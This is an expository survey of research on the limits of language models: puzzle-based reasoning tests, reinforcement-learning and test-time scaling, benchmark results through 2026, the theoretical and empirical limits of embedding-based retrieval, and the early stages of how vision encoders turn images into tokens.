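A model may fail even on a short prompt if the answer takes many steps that each depend on the one before. Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Faith and Fate* (2023) with multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 percent of the time. After extra training on multiplication, GPT-3 did very well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on almost all larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched fragments of calculations from their training text instead of applying a general method.

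Those models wrote little before they answered. In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought first. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps.

### Puzzles of increasing size

Shojaee and colleagues, most of them at Apple, chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time, and used a simulator to check every move:

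- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, it swaps n red checkers with n blue ones along a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, it takes n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
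- In Blocks World, it rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves), but with 8 or more disks (at least 255 moves), hardly any of the solutions in its reasoning were right.

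Two other results are harder to explain. The models wrote longer reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They also failed at about the same puzzle size as before when the prompt contained a correct algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Following an algorithm should take far less work than finding one, so the difficulty seems to lie mainly in carrying out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

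### How much of the collapse was real

Critics replied within days that the models had run out of room. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) estimates that a move takes about 10 tokens. A model that lists M moves once then needs 10M tokens, while one that repeats the whole list after every move needs about 5M²:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list the moves once | Tokens to repeat the list after every move |
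|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | 20,000 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,000 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 84 million |

With a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model that repeats the list of Tower of Hanoi moves can't get past 6 disks, but one that writes the list once can fit the moves for 12. The models seem to have come closer to writing it once. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with only 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. On the 12-disk puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves, long before it could have run out of tokens. The token limit would matter for 13 disks or more, but it doesn't explain a collapse at 8.

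The objection to River Crossing is much stronger. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat with k seats can take n pairs across only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, so puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. They have since limited the test to fewer than six pairs.

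*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* found that models could solve River Crossing puzzles with over 100 pairs when the puzzles were solvable. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. With a four-seat boat, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, and repeating this pattern takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips. The error in the test also doesn't explain every failure, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing examples are rare on the web, which would mean this failure is partly due to a shortage of training examples.

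Models did much better when asked for a program instead of a list of moves. In a preliminary test, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, and they succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. This program appears in many textbooks, so the test shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out its 32,767 moves themselves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* instead let a model make one move at a time and see the new position after each. The model should no longer have had to remember where the disks were, but its performance still collapsed.

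The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Reasoning models from 2025 made mistakes when they had to write out a few hundred exact moves, even with a correct procedure and enough room for the output. A chain of thought of 255 steps is well within what a transformer can do in principle, so this isn't a hard limit of the kind that circuit complexity establishes. A model that can run a short program avoids the difficulty altogether.

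### What training rewards

Mohsin and colleagues attribute failures like these to the training objective. They argue that next-token prediction rewards a model for completing familiar patterns, not for carrying out algorithms or checking its logic.

The training objective rewards inference, but weakly. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation. A model that works it out gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, and a model that guesses gives it 0.01. Working it out lowers the loss on that token by 4.6 nats but lowers the average loss by only about 0.0005 nats, roughly what Chinchilla would gain from one percent more text. Training therefore favours learning common phrases long before rare calculations, which is a reason for slow progress but doesn't imply that progress must stop.

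Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the balance. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. All of the reward now depends on the result. Mohsin and colleagues object that the reward ignores the steps, so the reasoning text may be mere decoration. They write the probability of an answer Y to a question X as a sum over every possible reasoning text Z:

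P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X)

Suppose a model writes careful reasoning half of the time and is then right in 80 percent of cases, and writes careless reasoning otherwise and is right in 20 percent. Its overall accuracy is 50 percent. Training can raise this to as much as 80 percent just by making careful reasoning more common, so the reward favours useful steps. If both kinds of reasoning led to the right answer equally often, training would not make either more common, and the objection would hold. The objection therefore applies mainly to questions that a model can answer without reasoning. Checking only the answer still has a weakness, because flawed steps earn the full reward when they happen to end in the right answer.

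### New abilities or better use of old ones

Reinforcement learning can reward an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, asked whether such training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. The trained models did better than the base models they started from when given one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them.

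For example, a base model might solve problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training then raises the success rate on A to 80 percent but lowers the rate on B to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that works on A. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5 to 40 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 93 to 50 percent.

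Shojaee and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where ordinary models matched reasoning models given the same number of tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles and on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where their lead was larger on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones. The larger lead in 2025 may reflect an advantage on harder problems, or the 2024 problems may have leaked into the training text. People found the 2025 competition easier than the 2024 one, which favours the second explanation.

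Pass@k also gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 percent chance of including the right answer. Mohsin and colleagues cite a stricter measure from Wen and colleagues (2025), which requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. Reinforcement learning produces gains on this measure that don't show up in pass@k.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion more directly. It trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including some that the base model failed however many attempts it had. The trained model could solve some of these. Short training on familiar mathematics may therefore mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do, while longer training on less familiar tasks may give it new abilities.

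The distinction matters less in practice than it seems to. If a base model would need a million attempts to find a proof, the proof is effectively out of its reach, and training that makes the model likely to find it on the first attempt is useful. But when a base model almost never succeeds, there are almost no successes for training to reward, which is one way the returns from training can run out.

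### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) measured these returns in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 is the score before it starts, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

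With R0 at 20 percent, A at 60 percent and B at 1, the score is 24 percent when C is a tenth of M, 40 percent when C equals M, 56 percent at ten times M and 59.6 percent at a hundred times M. Around the midpoint, each tenfold increase in C adds about 16 points, so the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale and the ceiling is hard to see. At higher compute, the gap below the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, much as the excess loss does in ordinary training.

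Khatri and colleagues found that some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while many others only affected how quickly the model approached it. A larger model also had a higher ceiling. For their best recipe, ScaleRL, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run predicted its results at 100,000 GPU-hours. That is only a doubling, though, and the ceiling is a fitted constant like the irreducible loss, so it may shift in a much longer run. It is also specific to the model and the set of problems used.

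Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that scaling reinforcement learning is expensive. From OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, he estimated that an improvement that took 100 times as much compute at inference would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Much of the benefit of such training also comes from longer reasoning, which the developer pays for with every answer rather than once.

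Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. This weakens Ord's case as a forecast of what users will pay, since an answer that is too expensive this year may be cheap in two years. But it doesn't answer his point about the shape of the curve, because at any one time the next improvement still costs several times as much as the last.

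### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A developer can also use more compute on each question without changing the model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problem many times. On a set of real software bugs, the share that a model fixed at least once rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. Across several tasks, each tenfold increase in attempts added about the same number of percentage points, so the gain was close to logarithmic.

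On a single problem, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of attempts. The average over many problems improves more slowly because the problems vary in difficulty. Take four problems that a model solves in 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent of attempts. The expected number solved is 0.8 after 10 attempts, 1.7 after 100, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.6 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about one solved problem, much as ten times the training text adds a further set of rare facts.

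Extra attempts are useful only if the correct one can be identified. If a test program can recognise a correct answer, each extra attempt raises the chance of success. Without such a program, a common method is to take the most frequent answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it is right, and more attempts don't help. An imperfect verifier also limits the gains. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is correct, and the verifier accepts all correct answers and 1 percent of wrong ones. Only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are then correct, and more attempts won't change that share. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and choosing with a learned scoring model both stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

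Making a single chain of thought longer also usually helps, but the gains shrink as it grows. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots models at several levels of reasoning effort, notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases.

Longer reasoning sometimes does harm. On the small puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks built to provoke such failures. In one, a simple counting question includes irrelevant probabilities, and the longer Claude models reasoned, the more often these misled them. More inference compute is therefore not a safe substitute for a better model, particularly when nothing checks the result.

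### Tests that models have since passed

The puzzle experiments used models that are now old. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Epoch AI corrected the set in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for much of the change. Even if half of the original problems had been impossible to get right, the 2025 score would have been only about 10 percent on the other half.

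FrontierMath problems resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet started, instead measure how well a system handles unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each one. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

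ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a model has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. For each level completed, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finishes every level but needs ten times as many actions scores 1 percent, and cutting that to 1.26 times as many would raise the score to 63 percent. The scores therefore exaggerate changes in how many games a model can finish. They don't explain the early results away, though. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions, and under that rule every completed level earns at least 4 percent, so a score below 1 percent means that a model failed to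 finish most levels.

The other complication is the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and determines what it can remember between moves. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model reached 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's explanation, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), is that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Chollet accepted general-purpose settings like these as fair, provided developers report them and their cost.

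Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gives 0.50 percent as the best score at launch. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With reasoning kept between moves |
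|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures for these models come from a single secondary report. Faisal gives a winning score of 91.25 percent for the ARC-AGI-2 competition, and the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), gives the same number.

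GPT-6 Astra's results also show that more reasoning can lower the total cost of a task. On the standard harness, the model scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7 percent at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. With more reasoning before each move, it finished the games in fewer moves and used fewer tokens overall. This saving is only possible on tasks where mistakes create more work. On a single exam question, longer reasoning costs more. The gains in accuracy still shrank at higher effort levels, from 16 points between medium and high to 4.5 and then 3.4 points for the next two steps.

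These scores overturn several older verdicts. GPT models lagged behind people on ARC puzzles in a 2024 evaluation, which Mohsin and colleagues cite as evidence that next-token training falls short of reasoning, but that result describes the models of the time. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, so the claim that current methods might face a barrier to general reasoning also looks much weaker. However, neither test requires a model to write out thousands of exact moves without a program, so the narrower Tower of Hanoi finding still holds for the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested.

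The cause and extent of the gains are less clear. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and may have trained it on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Model size alone is also a poor explanation. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. This was higher than the score of the previous year's competition winner, although the two were tested on different sets of puzzles.

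Long practical tasks remain harder. In November 2026, the best score was 53.9 percent on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and 69.9 percent on FrontierSWE v2, which tests programming, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a user's account of the newest Claude model, says the model is still well behind people on important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts.

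## Why retrieval misses or misuses evidence

A search can fetch facts that a model never learned and cannot produce by reasoning longer. In the usual design, a system splits its documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The system also turns each question into a vector. It then scores each passage by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products, and puts the k highest-scoring passages into the language model's input.

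The search may fail to fetch the evidence, or the model may fail to use it. Suppose the search fetches the right passage for 80 percent of questions and the model uses it in 90 percent of those cases. The model then uses the right evidence for 72 percent of questions. If a question needs two passages and the search finds each independently, the figure falls to 58 percent.

Mohsin and colleagues turn this product into a minimum failure rate, which would be 28 percent for questions that need one passage. But the formula only describes how often a model uses the evidence, and a model can sometimes answer correctly without it. If it could answer from memory 30 percent of the questions where it doesn't use the evidence, it would fail on only about 20 percent of all questions.

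### Can one vector return every set of documents?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that a system cannot retrieve some evidence because its vectors have too few dimensions (the numbers that make up a vector). They consider n documents and require that, for every possible set of k documents, some query returns exactly that set. Each document in the set must outscore every document outside it by at least 2γ, where scores run from -1 to 1 and γ is called the margin.

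Suppose one query should return Ann and Bob, and another should return Ann and Carl. The query for Ann and Bob must score Bob above Carl by 2γ, and the query for Ann and Carl must score Carl above Bob by 2γ. With vectors of length one, this is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart. The same holds for any two sets, and d dimensions have room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d vectors that far apart. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, then

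d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models have about 4,096.

They also built a test, LIMIT, from very simple texts. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that one person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Exactly two people match each query. All the matches come from a group of 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

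Two of the methods they compared do not use a single vector. BM25, a standard keyword search, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. A multi-vector model keeps a vector for every token, matches each query token with the most similar token in the document, and adds up the scores. The table gives recall, the share of right documents among those returned:

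| Search method | Top 2 of 46 documents | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, multi-vector | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25, keywords | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

Keyword search did best because the queries used the same words as the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the liked things in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and Qwen3's by 39 percent.

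A lack of dimensions does not explain why the single-vector models failed. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of the 46 documents, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed. Training a 1,024-dimensional model on new examples of the same kind raised its recall in the top ten to only 2.8 percent, while training it on the test queries raised recall to 99.8 percent. LIMIT therefore exposes a weakness in these models other than the one the theorem describes.

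### The margin matters more than the dimension

The argument in the first version of the paper set no minimum margin. It used sign rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions needed to rank every right document above every wrong one, however small the gap. Weller and colleagues have since moved this argument to an appendix, because older mathematics shows that this number is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are.

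Five dimensions are therefore enough for pairs. Document number t can have the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴), and a query that should return documents 3 and 7 can have the vector (-441, 420, -142, 20, -1). Its score for document t is then -(t - 3)²(t - 7)², which is zero for documents 3 and 7 and negative for all others. Scaling the vectors to length one does not change which scores are zero.

However, the gaps become extremely small. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) analyses a construction of this size and guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10^-26 for pairs from a million documents. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, so rounding would destroy the ranking.

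Bangachev and colleagues then ask how many dimensions are needed for a useful gap between the scores of the documents in a set and the scores of the rest. If all document vectors are at right angles to each other, a query that points towards the sum of k of them scores 1/√k on each of those and zero on the rest, a gap of 1/√k. When the collection is much larger than k, no arrangement gives a noticeably larger gap for every set of k documents. For sets of 100, the largest possible gap is therefore about 0.1. The figures of 425 and 3,296 dimensions assume a gap of 0.2, which is impossible with any number of dimensions.

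The main result is that a number of dimensions proportional to

k ln(n/k)

is both necessary and enough to get close to the best gap. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies this by only 1.6. Going from sets of ten to sets of 1,000 in a collection of a million multiplies it by 60. Large collections are therefore much less of a problem than questions with many right documents. The constants in the proof are too large to say how many dimensions a real system should have.

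Experiments by Weller and colleagues with directly optimised vectors suggested a harsher limit. Training failed at 47 documents with 12 dimensions and at 626 with 45, and they extrapolated a limit of 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different loss, which treats each pair of query and document as a separate yes-or-no question. With this loss, training needed only about five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. Much of the apparent limit therefore came from the training loss, though neither group's vectors had to represent real text.

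### Real queries

None of these theorems proves that real queries exceed the capacity of a single vector, because people ask for only a tiny fraction of all possible sets of documents. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict which kinds of sets a model will miss.

Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the capacity directly on 20 datasets, including LIMIT. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search for the best vector for each query. These vectors achieved at least 95 percent recall on nearly all the datasets. The exception was a COVID-19 dataset where the typical query has 529 relevant documents. The query vectors that trained models produced rarely exceeded 50 percent recall and often stayed below 25 percent.

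The 95 percent ceiling is easy to reach. When a query has one right document, that document's own vector always works as the query vector, because no other unit vector scores higher against it. The method also accepts very small gaps. It shows that good answers are possible with these document vectors, but not that any model could learn to find them from the wording of a question.

Learning seems to be the main obstacle. On BRIGHT, a set of questions whose answers often share few words with them, Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned two embedding models:

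| Model | Recall on training queries | Recall on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 768 dimensions | 95.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, 2,560 dimensions | 98.2% | 24.5% |

The larger model did better on new queries but still missed three quarters of the right documents. On LIMIT, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model found 6.8 percent of the right documents for new queries, while a fine-tuned multi-vector model found 99.8 percent. A multi-vector model can directly match "who likes apples" with the word "apples" in a document, so it has less to learn.

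Wikum and colleagues also prove that a task can be hard to learn even when a small network could do it perfectly. In their task, which they call contrived, changing one keyword can completely change which documents are right. A learner that sees only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to beat chance. But a learner that can inspect individual examples solves it quickly with simultaneous equations, using about two examples per keyword. The proof therefore gives a possible reason for slow learning.

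The evidence for a dimensional limit is better for queries that combine many conditions. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal et al., 2026) considers queries with m conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". It proves that single vectors need a number of dimensions exponential in m, while multi-vector representations need a size of order m^6. This doesn't contradict the limit of 2k + 1, because k also grows exponentially with m in the paper's construction. The construction is also enormous, giving each document 772 million yes-or-no properties even with only two conditions.

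Their benchmark, ANDOR, has 50,000 products and more realistic queries of this form. Multi-vector models did 2 to 10 times as well as single-vector ones before fine-tuning. Afterwards, their recall was still up to 2.5 times as high in the top two results and up to twice as high in the top 100. The gap remained in Jina v4, which learns both kinds of embedding together, so a difference in training is unlikely to explain it. Single vectors might have too few dimensions, or they might have enough but be harder to learn. Applying Wikum and colleagues' method to ANDOR would help to determine which.

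Multi-vector search takes more storage and time than single-vector search. At 128 numbers per token, a 500-token passage takes 64,000 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a large single vector. *LEMUR* (2026) notes that slow searches have limited the adoption of multi-vector search, and reports a method about ten times as fast as earlier ones.

### More passages or better ones

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the evidence is among them, but it also lengthens the input and adds weaker matches. In the full LIMIT test, retrieving the top 100 documents instead of the top 2 raised the multi-vector model's recall from 23 to 55 percent. At about 100 tokens per document, the input would grow from 200 tokens to 10,000.

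The best number of passages depends on how well the model copes with the extra text. These figures are invented, but extend the earlier example:

| Passages in the input | Evidence fetched | Evidence used, if fetched | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 20 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% | 54% |

A retriever that ranks passages one by one doesn't account for repetition among them. If a question needs two facts, ten passages that repeat one of them can push out the only passage that contains the other. Splitting documents can also separate a rule from its exception, and the retriever may miss both if neither part resembles the question closely enough.

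Many systems therefore fetch perhaps 100 passages, then have a slower model reread them and keep the best few. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents from the small version of the LIMIT benchmark and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. But rereading can't recover documents that the search missed. On the full LIMIT, the best single-vector model fetched 18.9 percent of the right documents in its top 100, so even a perfect second stage could not return more than that share.

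Mohsin and colleagues claim that as a system retrieves more, the mutual information with the target falls. Mutual information measures how much the passages reduce uncertainty about the answer. They give no derivation, and the claim is false if the system keeps the earlier passages. For an answer Y and passages D1 and D2,

I(Y; D1, D2) = I(Y; D1) + I(Y; D2 | D1)

The last term, the information D2 adds once D1 is known, is never negative. If one passage identifies the answer among eight equally likely options, it supplies 3 bits. Adding nine useless passages leaves the total at 3 bits but lowers the average to 0.3 bits per passage. The total can fall only if new passages push old ones out of the input.

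An extra passage can still lower accuracy if the model weighs the evidence poorly. Suppose one passage gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, and an independent second passage does so 60 percent of the time. An ideal model would follow the more reliable passage and stay at 90 percent, but a model that picks at random whenever the passages disagree would fall to 75 percent. Weighing the passages better could avoid this loss without any change to the search.

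### Distractors and conflicting sources

A distractor is a passage that resembles the evidence but doesn't answer the question. Mohsin and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which a single irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by up to 30 percent, and passages closer in meaning to the question did more harm. Tests of long inputs similarly found that related filler does more damage than random filler.

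They go further and argue that attention guarantees such distraction, because small differences in score become exponentially large differences in weight. But the attention formula gives more weight to whichever score is higher, and it doesn't determine whether that is the evidence's or the distractor's. A distractor that scores 1 higher than the evidence gets 2.7 times as much attention, while evidence that scores 5 higher than the distractor gets 148 times as much.

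Mohsin and colleagues also describe the model's answer as a weighted average of the answers it would give from each passage alone. But models with several layers can work out the profession of John's mother from two passages, one giving her name and the other her job. Averaging could not produce that answer, because neither passage is enough alone. Gemini's perfect score on the small LIMIT shows that a strong model can also pick out the right documents among 44 similar ones, but that test used short, simple texts, so it provides little evidence about subtle distractors.

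Retrieved text can also contradict what the model learned in training. According to 2024 studies cited by Mohsin and colleagues, models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and on the text when they are less confident. This is sensible for rare facts, but it can produce an outdated answer when a well-known fact has recently changed.

Mohsin and colleagues describe the choice of answer as a weighted sum of two scores, with weight λ on the model's memory and 1 - λ on the retrieved text. Suppose the old answer scores 3 points higher on memory and the new answer scores 3 points higher on the text. The old answer wins if λ is above one half and the new one wins if it is below, so a slight change in wording could reverse the result when λ is near one half.

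The paper's rule for predicting the winner is wrong. It subtracts the old answer's lead in the text from its lead in memory and uses the sign of the result. In a conflict, the lead in memory is positive and the lead in the text is negative, so the result is always positive, here 3 - (-3) = 6, and the rule always predicts the same winner. Under the correct rule, memory wins when λ times the old answer's lead in memory is larger than (1 - λ) times the new answer's lead in the text. This rule doesn't prevent training from teaching a model when to trust each source, so conflict is not a hard limit.

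### Searches directed by the model

Most of these findings concern a single search using the user's own words. A model can instead read the search results, write a new query and search again. For the question about John's mother, it can search for her name first and then for her profession.

Further searches also give the model more chances to find a passage it missed. In Wikum and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model found 24.5 percent of the right documents on BRIGHT. If reworded queries succeeded independently at that rate, five searches would find 75 percent. Real queries are not independent, and rewording may not help if the embedding model represents the subject poorly. But a term found in the first results could make the next query much better.

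Splitting a query can also avoid the need for a single vector that retrieves an unusual combination of documents. For "novels from 1849 or novels by George Sand", a model can run two ordinary searches and merge the results. Conditions joined by "and" are harder. If 5,000 products are red and 5,000 are cotton, the top 100 results for each search may have no product in common, even though many products are both. The model then needs either a search tool that can filter by attributes or many more searches.

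The quality of the search still matters when a model directs it. Agarwal and colleagues report that multi-vector models currently lead on BrowseComp+, a benchmark for complex searches by AI agents. Search already makes scores nearly perfect on short factual questions, as the SimpleQA Verified results showed. But questions with many conditions take more rounds of searching, and each round gives the model more text to read and uses more inference compute. The model also has to decide when to stop, which is hardest when the evidence may not exist, because the model can't tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find.

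## Why models misread images

A language model can read a retrieved passage directly, but it can use a picture only as a list of vectors. Most vision-language models, which accept both text and images, have three parts. An encoder turns the image into vectors, a connector converts these vectors to the format of the language model's tokens, and the language model processes them along with the question. The encoder or connector can lose detail, and the language model can fail to use the detail it receives.

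### From pixels to tokens

A typical encoder shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. A patch has 196 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 numbers. The encoder multiplies these numbers by a matrix to get one vector per patch, then passes the vectors through transformer layers, which can combine information from different patches.

Shrinking an image before it is cut into patches destroys detail. When a square photograph 3,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 224 pixels, a letter 40 pixels high ends up 3 pixels high. Cutting the image into patches doesn't have to lose any more detail, although Mohsin and colleagues claim that it irreversibly loses anything smaller than a patch. CLIP ViT-L/14, a widely used encoder, turns the 588 colour values in each patch into 1,024 numbers, and a matrix of that shape can preserve all the original values.

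The connector may compress the image further. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model described in *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), it merges each square of four neighbouring patches into one vector of 2,048 numbers, so the language model receives 64 vectors instead of 256. Each vector could in principle still hold the detail, since 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each provide 32,768 bits and the colour values of four patches take up 18,816. The detail that survives therefore depends more on training than on the size of the vectors.

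More tokens can even make an image harder to read. *SemVink* (2025) tested models on pictures with a large figure hidden in a detailed scene. The models recognised the figure only after the researchers shrank the picture. In one example, they found it when the image had 6 or 10 consecutive tokens of repeated information but not when it had 666. The models' attention went to the background detail, much as related filler in a long text draws attention away from the evidence.

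### Where the detail goes

CLIP learned from pictures and captions collected from the web. Training adjusts it so that each picture's vector is closer to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. If a picture shows a dog and no other caption mentions one, CLIP can match the picture to its caption by recognising the dog, without registering which way it faces.

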